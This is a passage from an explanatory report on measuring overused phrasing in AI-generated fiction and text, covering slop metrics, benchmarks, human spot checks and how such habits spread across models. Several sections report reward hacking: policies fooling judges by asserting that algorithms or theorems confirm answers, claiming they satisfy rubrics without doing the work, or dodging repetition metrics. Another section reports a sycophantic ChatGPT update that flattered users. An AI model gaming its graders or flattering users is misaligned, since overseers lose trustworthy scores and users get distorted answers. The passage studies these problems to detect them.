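The figure for Elara is so large mainly because almost nobody outside fiction has that name. Plain counts are sometimes more striking. One version of Mistral Small used "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 prompts, which a reader would notice without comparing it to a baseline.

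Paech and colleagues compared the fingerprints of 67 models. "Flickered" was in the top 120 words for all but one of them, and "voice barely whisper" was in the top 40 three-word phrases for 46. They also measured how differently each pair of models ranked the same items, and used these differences to build a family tree. Models from the same family tended to be on the same branch.

Of the models compared, a version of Gemma that the team had trained to avoid its own overused phrases came closest to the human authors. The same kind of count was used both to choose the phrases to remove and to evaluate the result, which makes the result less impressive.

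Some words may be shared because of the prompts rather than habit. "Containment" was on 78% of the lists and "addendum" on 75%. Both are typical of mock official reports, a popular form of online fiction, and the prompts may have asked for such reports.

### EQ-Bench's slop score

Developers often want one number for a text rather than a fingerprint of a model, and EQ-Bench publishes a slop score for this purpose. The documentation for Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* describes the groundwork, which is to profile the outputs of several models and combine the results into standard lists of overused words and phrases. A program can then check any new text against the lists.

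The *slop score* tool counts words and three-word phrases that appear on its lists, along with contrasts like "not just X, it was Y". Its documentation gives rough reference values of about 10 for human writing, 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper 40s for GPT-4o and the upper 70s for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human writing doesn't score zero because people use these words too. In the tool's example text, a single "fundamentally" counts as a hit, though one use of a word isn't evidence of overuse.

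A standard list makes scores comparable, but it goes out of date. A new model that overuses different phrases could get a low score because nobody has added them to the list yet.

### SlopBench and the missing middle

The largest attempt to rank current models this way is *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, September 2026). *SlopBench* collected 19,928 texts from 18 models, which each completed 112 writing tasks up to ten times. The tasks were emails, essays, workplace chat and social posts, with no fiction. All three researchers work at Slashy, which makes an AI email program.

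The benchmark scores sixteen classes of marker, including "delve", "reach out", em dashes and "not X but Y" constructions. A class scores 0 if a model uses it no more often than people do, and the score rises linearly to 100 at three times the human rate. A class that never appears in the human text scores 50 if the model uses it at all.

With sixteen classes and four kinds of writing, there are 64 combinations. The median scores across the models fell almost entirely at the two ends of the scale:

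| Median score | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 (no more than people) | 33 |
| Between 0 and 100 on the sliding scale | 1 |
| 100 (at least three times the human rate) | 15 |
| Flat 50 (absent from the human text) | 3 |
| No score (neither people nor models used it) | 12 |

The scale mostly shows whether a model overuses something and little about how much. A model that uses a phrase three times as often as people do scores 100, the same as one that uses it thirty times as often. "Delve" and "tapestry", probably the best-known signs of machine writing, had a median of zero wherever they were scored.

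Genre also affects these measurements. Paech and colleagues found "not X, it's Y" constructions up to 6.3 times as often in some models' writing as in human text, but in SlopBench's emails, chat and social posts, the median model used them no more than people did. The two teams also used different search patterns, so genre may not explain all of the difference.

The models differ little on the markers, so the markers have little effect on the ranking. The overall score also covers length, paragraph rhythm and repeated openings. After weighting, the gap between the best and worst models on markers accounts for roughly 3 points of the overall score, while the gap on repeated openings accounts for more than 20.

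The measure of repeated openings requires no human text. For each task, it finds the most common first five words among the ten answers and calculates the share of answers that begin with them. After a correction for chance, six matching openings out of ten score 56. Mistral Large scored 91 on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro 25. Removing greetings and any headings lowered Mistral Large's score only to 90, so greetings explain little of its repetition.

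The full ranking is unstable. Mistral Large ranked worst under 97% of 500 random reweightings, but none of them kept all 18 models in the same order. When Roongta and colleagues resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large's rank was certain. The ranking also depends on the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored best on emails and chat but second worst on social posts. They recommend reading the separate scores instead of the total.

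### Do models overuse em dashes?

SlopBench's clearest marker was the em dash, which every model used far more often than people did in all four kinds of writing. But *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, May 2026) reports that models use em dashes at an average of 18.4% of the human rate.

| | SlopBench | Mahapatra |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 18 recent ones, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 13 mostly older or smaller ones, five without instruction training |
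| Tasks | Emails, essays, chat, social posts | Essays on 15 topics, such as remote work |
| Human text | Old emails, blogs, tweets and Discord messages | The Pile and Dolma, two large training collections |
| Human rate | 0 to 0.041 per 1,000 words | About 0.4 to 0.7 per 1,000 tokens |

Differences in the human text used for comparison explain part of the conflict. People rarely type a true em dash in emails and tweets, while the Pile and Dolma include edited prose. The em dash rates in the Pile and Dolma are roughly ten or more times the highest rate in SlopBench's corpora, so the same model would appear to overuse em dashes much less when compared with them.

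That can't be the whole explanation, because even the SlopBench model that used em dashes least averaged 1.5 per 1,000 words, about three times the Pile's rate. The models or the tasks must also differ. Newer models are the more likely reason, since even among Mahapatra's models, GPT-4o-mini used em dashes 29% more than the baseline. Running both sets of models on the same prompts would settle the question, but neither study did so.

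Neither study covers fiction. Many novelists use dashes heavily, so a developer who relied on SlopBench to penalise dashes in stories would be applying the standards of office email to fiction.

### Counting repetition without a list

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* avoids the choice of human text by measuring only how much a model repeats itself. The researchers collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. Their Slop Ratio is the chance that two characters, picked at random from one model's stories, have the same name:

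Slop Ratio = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names / (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. Suppose a model's stories have ten characters: four Elaras, three Eliases, a Marta, a Tom and an Ines. The ratio is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 20%. The real models averaged 7.3% with no special instructions, so about one in 14 random pairs of characters shared a name.

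This measure works in any language and catches names that nobody has listed, which is useful because a model's most common names in one language overlap little with those in another. However, it doesn't show how much repetition is normal. Real people share names too, and the researchers leave open how much repetition is right for fiction.

The researchers also tried telling the models to avoid clichéd names. On average, the Slop Ratio rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. An instruction aimed at one habit can also leave another in place or make it worse. When the researchers compared the first four words of each story, they found that in one set the instruction had raised the share with the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%. This was a single extreme case, and for the typical model the most common opening accounted for only about 3–4% of stories.

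### Marking passages by hand

All these methods start from what a program can count. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, started from what bothers readers. They asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop, and sorted the answers into seven types of problem:

- **Usefulness:** too little content for the length, or content that is off the point.
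- **Information:** factual errors, or a slanted or missing point of view.
- **Style:** repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence, or an unsuitable tone, which includes wordiness and needlessly complex words.

Irrelevance came up most often, in nine answers. Repetition came up in seven and complex vocabulary in only one.

Three professional copy-editors then marked passages in news articles and short answers to search questions, and labelled each passage by type. They often marked the same places. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another marked, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.11. A second statistic, better suited to uncommon labels, gave 0.07 to 0.21.

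Still, the more passages an editor marked, the more likely a text was to get the label. Irrelevance, thin content and tone were the strongest predictors overall. Factual errors and poor structure mattered more in the short answers. These texts weren't stories, and in a story, a scene that seems irrelevant at first may matter later.

Automatic measures predicted the editors' labels poorly. The best combination used only sentence structure, and it ranked a slop text above a non-slop text 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Measures of vocabulary did worse. Language models also matched the editors poorly. Given the same guide, GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop. Shaib and colleagues conclude that measuring slop automatically remains an unsolved problem.

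### What counts miss

A phrase list can't detect an empty metaphor with new wording. "Her grief was a ledger the tide refused to sign" means very little, but none of its words are typical of machine writing. The combination may never have appeared before, in which case its overuse ratio would be undefined. A story with fifty such sentences could get a perfect score, and so could much of the nonsense that GPT models rated highly in Heilig's tests.

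Tramel wanted *Slop Guard* to be "a linter rather than a critic", meaning a program that mechanically flags fixed patterns. Such a program would pass bland prose that contains none of the listed patterns. Counting overused words also penalises "whispered" even in a scene where two people are hiding.

These gaps matter more if the count is used as a reward. The LessWrong essay *on slop 1* describes repeatedly revising text against two slop graders. After six rounds the score was usually at or near zero, which shows only that the graders detected little or no remaining slop. The essay calls one of the graders "still hackable".

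In the name study, the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 favourite names and banned them. Repetition of those names fell by 97%, but repetition of all names fell by only about 77%, because the models adopted new favourites, such as Hemlock for one version of Gemma. A score based only on the banned list would therefore have overstated the improvement. The names also became stranger. In English, the share that appeared in a register of real first names dropped from 52% to 20%, and one Llama model, which had rarely named its characters before, called 78 of them Zorvath.

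A running count of names worked better than a fixed list. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names, and a program rejected any name that was becoming too common. The average Slop Ratio fell to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the multiple options, which cut the ratio by 89% without the running count.

Even so, some repetition had shifted to forms the measure couldn't detect. The three most common names from one Gemini model were now Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the Slop Ratio treats as three different names. When the researchers counted only first names, the average ratio was 1.0% instead of 0.4%. This happened without reinforcement learning. A policy trained for thousands of steps to lower the count would have far more chances to exploit such gaps.

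## What do human spot checks catch that scores miss?

Counting only catches habits that someone has thought to count, and developers find many of the others by reading what the model writes. Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a bug found this way. The team had fine-tuned a small chat model, SmolLM3, and its benchmark scores looked fine, but when they asked it to talk like a pirate, it ignored the request. An error in the code had deleted the persona instructions from every training example. Fixing the error didn't change the benchmark scores.

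### When to read, and what to compare

Nobody can read everything a policy writes during training, so developers track a few easy-to-compute measurements and read samples when one of them changes. Useful measurements are the average length, the share of stories with the same opening words, and the gap between the scores from the training judge and from a judge not used in training.

These measurements show that something has changed, but often not why. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with reinforcement learning on maths problems, the reward and the length of the answers rose together, even though the model was in a mode for short answers. The team couldn't have told from a graph of length whether the extra text was padding or useful work. The answers showed that the model had started to reason at length anyway, writing "Wait" and rechecking its sums. Its accuracy on new problems had also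 improved, so the team kept some of the extra length and penalised the rest.

For fiction, it helps to have successive checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, answer the same prompts. A reader can then compare the stories and see which problems have developed. In Motwani and colleagues' run with a fixed rubric, a standard measure of repeated phrases rose only from 11.5 to 13.6, an increase a developer might dismiss. But one of the stories introduces a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by a string of punctuation marks where the name of a newspaper presumably belonged. A developer who read that sentence would have reason to stop the run and investigate.

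*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar comparison on tasks other than fiction. The researchers examined responses from different training steps and found that responses increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give these responses high scores, but the scores fell when the researchers regraded the responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text.

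The highest-scoring stories are a good place to look for exploits, because an exploit that works will be overrepresented there. That also makes the exploit look more common than it is, so a developer who wants to estimate its rate needs a random sample of stories, preferably with one per prompt.

Some habits are visible only across several stories. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a study of machine-written mysteries, found extremely similar character names across stories. It also points out that a model that always wrote the same story would get an artificially high coherence score, because a reader who knew the story could predict every paragraph. A developer who read three of these stories in a row would notice the repetition.

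### How many stories are enough?

Suppose a habit appears in a share p of the policy's stories, and a developer reads n stories at random. The chance of seeing the habit at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a habit appears in 5% of stories, someone who reads ten has a 40% chance of seeing it. Reading 59 raises the chance to about 95% (1 − 0.95^59).

One sighting doesn't show a pattern, because any writer might open one story at dawn. Three sightings are better evidence. To be 95% sure of getting them, the developer has to read enough stories that the combined chance of seeing the habit zero, one or two times is below 5%:

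(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) + [n × (n − 1) / 2] × p² × (1 − p)^(n−2) < 0.05

For the 5% habit, this takes 124 stories. With 59 stories, the chance of seeing the habit at least three times is only 57%. The reading times below assume 1,000-word stories read at 250 words a minute.

| Share of stories with the habit | Stories for one sighting | Stories for three sightings | Reading time for three |
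|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 | 2 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 61 | 4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 124 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 628 | 42 hours |

These are best cases because they assume the reader recognises the habit every time. A reader who misses half the instances needs roughly twice as many stories.

Showing that a habit is spreading is even harder. Suppose a reader finds it in 3 of 60 stories from an early checkpoint and 9 of 60 from a later one. If the true rate were 10% at both checkpoints, chance alone would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Once a reader has identified the habit, it makes sense to automate the counting. A program can search every rollout for "Early morning" in seconds, but it can't do this for a sentimental ending, which is one reason Baldo and colleagues used a language model to find bad habits.

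### Predicting exploits before training

Developers can also sample the policy before training starts to estimate which exploits it is likely to find. Lyu and colleagues did this to calculate each exploit's exposure, which combines the policy's habits with the judge's weaknesses. All their results come from mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a program could check, not from stories.

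The team studied 14 known tricks, such as asserting that the answer is correct. They submitted each trick as the answer to 471 problems to measure a judge's weakness to it, and sampled 4,000 of the policy's answers on each set of problems to measure how often the policy used it. By the formula above, a trick that never appears in 4,000 answers almost certainly has a rate below 0.075%. At 256 answers per training step, it could produce at most about one undeserved reward every five steps. Every trick that took hold in the main runs started with an expected rate of nearly two undeserved rewards per step or more.

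The untouched model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760. To make the tricks more common, the researchers put each one into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. They rotated these rates among the tricks so that a trick's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges. They then did 36 main training runs with seven judges.

A harder test than these main runs came from six further ones, for which the team recorded its predictions in advance. Each starting model had learned just two tricks, one that it used more often and one that the judge accepted more often. These are the figures for one of the runs:

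| Trick | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Expected undeserved rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claiming that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |

The first trick took hold at step 60, within the predicted window of steps 44 to 153. In all six runs, the predicted trick was correct and took hold within the predicted window, although the windows were wide.

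Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the first successful trick with a rule, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had.

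A developer training a fiction model could use the same method, counting habits in a few thousand stories from the starting model and measuring how much each habit raises the judge's score in matched pairs. But Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 exploits beforehand and tested only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Fiction has no standard list of exploits, so someone would still have to read the stories to make one.

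### What slow readers notice

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranks models by the judgments of professional writers instead of a model judge. These writers include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy-editors who had done well on hundreds of earlier tasks for the company. By launch, they had made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of creative, business and everyday writing. Surge AI sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic leaderboards are unreliable.

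The company also criticises LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, saying its users often spend only a few seconds on a pair. The company's own slogan is "Hours, Not Seconds", but it doesn't report how long readers spend on each comparison, and most of its sample stories take only a few minutes to read.

A spot check of a few minutes is enough to catch errors that a skimming reader would miss. In one story, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) calls such contradictions of established facts continuity errors, and notes that spotting them takes common sense as well as comparing statements in the text. The diner story presumably never states that there is no chair, so the reader has to picture the booth and remember it.

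Another sample, a speech thanking a school for gift cards, quotes the phrase "Grocery and gas" and then calls it "Two little words on two little cards". The reader pointed out that the phrase has three words. A judge that gives points for emotional rhythm could easily reward that line.

Slow readers can also recognize a good story that a person voting after a few seconds might reject. One reader thought at first that a comic horror story by Kimi K2.5 didn't make sense, but changed their mind by the third paragraph and eventually called it brilliant.

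Surge AI mainly criticizes EQ-Bench, whose creative writing grader it says is based on Claude 3.7. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Instruct each wrote a short story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown about going from high school to college. Several readers unanimously preferred Gemini's story. One reader counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of Kimi's story and complained that it continued long past college, to a law degree and an ex-wife. EQ-Bench's grader rated Kimi's story better on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and avoiding clichés.

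According to the company, the grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than a coin toss. "As little as" suggests a low point rather than an average, and the company doesn't say how many comparisons it made. The company also suggests that the number of literary devices "reward-hacked" the grader. The example shows that the grader favours ornate prose, but not that anyone trained Kimi K2 on its scores.

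A bias like this would also matter for research on reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues used EQ-Bench to check whether their policy was exploiting its training judge. If both judges give high scores to metaphor-heavy prose, the check won't detect a policy that learns to produce it.

### Where human checks fall short

Human checks take so long that people often check only part of the results. Reading 124 stories takes a full working day, and doing that for each checkpoint in a run with twenty would take a month. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare their finished model with six others, but had people repeat only two of the comparisons. Even thousands of professional verdicts leave a lot of uncertainty. On Surge AI's current leaderboard of 35 models, the score ranges for second and tenth place overlap.

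Tired readers also start to skim, and then they miss the same things that hurried voters miss. Shorter sessions help. Mixing unlabeled stories from different checkpoints also helps, so that the reader's fading attention isn't mistaken for a change in the policy.

Readers also disagree. The three annotators in Wu and colleagues' evaluation tended to call a tie when differences were subtle. Shaib and colleagues found that professional copy-editors marked many of the same passages but hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Asking readers to mark specific passages should therefore give more consistent results than asking for an overall verdict.

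A vague verdict is also easy to overrule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company has since called the release "the wrong call" and committed to letting such concerns block a launch even when test results are good. The testers might have been harder to overrule if they had reported a count, such as flattery in 9 of 60 conversations.

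Careful readers can still miss a habit that looks charming in one story. Surge AI's site includes two sample stories, by Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a man who helps an elderly neighbour look for a cat that may not exist. The professional reader praised the first as original and criticised the second for its tropes. But in both, the neighbour wears a cardigan and the man searches under hydrangeas, then notices there are no food bowls and no scratches on the screen door. None of these details are in the prompt, and the reader didn't comment on the overlap.

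## How do the same verbal habits spread across models?

The stories with the matching cardigan and hydrangeas came from models made by two different companies, Anthropic and Google. One match could be a coincidence, but counts of phrases and character names show that many companies' models overuse the same ones. Researchers disagree about how similar the models are and which part of training causes the similarity. The best-documented case of a habit spreading comes from inside one company.

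### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors asked them to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

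The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose that added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

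The instructions could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected the training. One of its reinforcement learning rewards encouraged the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare texts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with texts for the same task that had neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward scored the texts with those words higher. The company doesn't say how much higher or describe how the reward worked, so it is unclear whether a model judge was involved.

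The reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 100 to 200 per 10,000 Nerdy responses, they might rise from 2 to 4 per 10,000 ordinary ones. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere.

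The habit then reached the next model through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as example texts, and some of these rollouts mentioned goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4. Its supervised data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

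OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the direct test. But the audit, the clustering and the parallel rise all fit its explanation, and nothing in its account suggests a better one. The reward was for conversational personality, not fiction, but a judge that slightly preferred one character name could have the same effect on a writing model, and the name could then spread to the company's other models.

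### How alike are different companies' models?

Much of the recent debate responds to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users make and collected 50 responses to each request. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1.

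In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, and sometimes shared exact wording. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of responses called it a weaver.

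Jiang and colleagues note that responses to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request should be fairly similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

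Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the time metaphors from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, so one metaphor dominated and many others were rare. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

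*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), first posted in July and since extended to 105 models, is a simpler test that doesn't use embeddings and includes a human comparison. It asked models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree," to which they answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Asking for something unusual mostly produced a different shared favourite. When 44 of the models were asked for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

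Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates surveyed around 2004 in 20 of the categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' responses, compared with 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students said "oak" first. The students were listing as many examples as they could, but that difference in task seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

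Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings and found that models' outputs had become less varied over three years of releases. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison with 25 measures on 15 models released from 2024 to 2026. The distance between different models' embeddings fell by 10%, but their sentences matched less closely, and their ways of opening and closing a response became much more different. Each model also repeated itself more on most measures.

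Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". Their prompts were general requests with any style instructions removed. If the same holds for fiction, shared plots and settings should be a bigger problem than shared sentences, although phrases like "voice barely above a whisper" also appear in the output of models from different companies.

### Four ways to acquire the same habit

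Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't look up why different models share verbal habits. The habits could plausibly spread by at least four routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Common pretraining text | Different companies' models already prefer the habit after pretraining alone |
| Similar human preference data | People choose texts with the habit over matched texts without it, and models trained on those choices pick it up |
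| Other models' outputs | A model acquires quirks peculiar to the model whose texts it imitated, and doesn't acquire them if developers filter those texts |
| Similar judges | Different companies' judges favour the habit in matched texts, and a policy trained with a different kind of judge doesn't learn it |

**Pretraining text** clearly contributes. Parikh took the most popular answers in each category, usually about six, and checked which one had the highest probability under several base models. The base models' top answer matched the 105 models' favourite in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the favourites, though. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers when the models named a vegetable.

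The lighthouse stories are harder to explain this way. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no other instructions. Just over half of the 20,000 stories had a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in published novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's open model.

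| Text | Uses of "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 |

The name is 13 times as common in the later data as in the pretraining fiction, so the later data is the likelier source. But the name is 46 times as common in the models' stories as in the later data. Hamilton and Mimno take this as a sign that training amplified a small set of stories, perhaps because they were inoffensive. The comparison may exaggerate the amplification, because many stories in the later data are fan fiction or adult stories, while the models in the test were asked for any story at all. A model may have learned to answer a request with no details by writing a generic story, the kind in which lighthouses were most concentrated.

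**Preference data** might have helped spread these habits. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories in OLMo 3's supervised data, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those in its reinforcement learning data. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning text in each preference pair. If the losing texts mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have taught the model to favor them. Zhang and colleagues found that human raters prefer familiar text. This typicality bias could push different companies' models in the same direction, but it may not explain "Elias", which is not a familiar name in fiction.

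The evidence that habits spread through training on **other models' outputs** is stronger, because researchers can control which model learns from which. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned from the texts of known teacher models. The students reproduced their own teacher's characteristic sequences of parts of speech more than those of other teachers, even after the researchers removed formatting markers that the students had copied.

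"Serendipity" may have spread this way. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts when asked to pick a word. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million supervised examples, but some of these involved a made-up random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. If a language model wrote those examples, it may have passed on its own tendency to choose that word. Nobody has yet tested this by retraining the model without those examples.

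There is less direct evidence on **similar judges**. Judges trained on the same labels are likely to share biases, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models may have done. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that judges' scores tracked people's ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. If several companies' judges favored the same responses in these near-ties, the models trained with them would converge on the same answers. The study did not test whether judges do this, because it compared them only with people.

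These routes overlap. For example, OLMo 3's preference data includes pairs judged by a GPT model, so a preference for a verbal habit could pass from OpenAI's judge to the Allen Institute's writing model even if no person shares it. Web text used for pretraining also contains a growing amount of machine writing.

### Which stage of training makes models alike?

A few open projects publish the model after each training stage, which lets researchers see when variety disappears. The usual order is pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and reinforcement learning.

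*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to fiction with the four stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The researchers cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points and had each version of the model write five continuations from each point. They also used 330 stories by less professional writers. One measure was how unevenly the topic changed from sentence to sentence, since human stories tend to linger and then jump. Another was how much style varied between stories.

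| Writer of the *New Yorker* continuations | Unevenness of topic changes | Variation in style (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The emotional range shrank as well. About 20% of the sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection the opening came from, so *New Yorker* stories lost the most. No readers took part, so the study can't show whether people find these continuations duller.

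Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause most of the loss of variation in this table, but the base model's variation is partly incoherence, and its instructions were in a different format. When Li and colleagues compared the five continuations of the same opening, 83% of the base model's variation in style remained after supervised fine-tuning and only about 40% after DPO, so preference optimisation had the larger effect on that measure. Reinforcement learning changed little on any measure. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, and don't claim to know which data or rewards were responsible.

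In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the problem further back, to pretraining. They first tested versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, on the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. For most requests, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages raised it only modestly. These scores are weak evidence of sameness, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between responses with different ideas.

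Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which used the five test topics. The model still developed favourites for four of the five topics. Next, they added one example metaphor for each test topic and counted how often its comparison came up in 100 attempts:

- If the example used the model's existing favourite, such as a river for time, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of attempts.
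- If it used the model's sixth most common choice, the figure was 1–12%.
- If it used an implausible food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model didn't learn it.

Supervised fine-tuning can introduce favourites, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify them. In their own experiment, the model learned the implausible time metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, and commercial training sets can contain thousands of examples of the same habit.

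They also got base models to converge without any further training. When asked only to complete a metaphor, Llama's base model compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", it chose a river 87% of the time. With the same prompt, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The preferences were therefore present before post-training, but they may not come from human writing, because the chatbot-style opening could steer a base model towards chatbot text it saw during pretraining.

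A third study suggests that the data matter more than the name of the training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base. The "Think" line learned to reason from the outputs of two other models, and the "Instruct" line then learned from a broader mix. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over 15 tasks.

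| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

When writing stories for Reddit prompts, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of their variety, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

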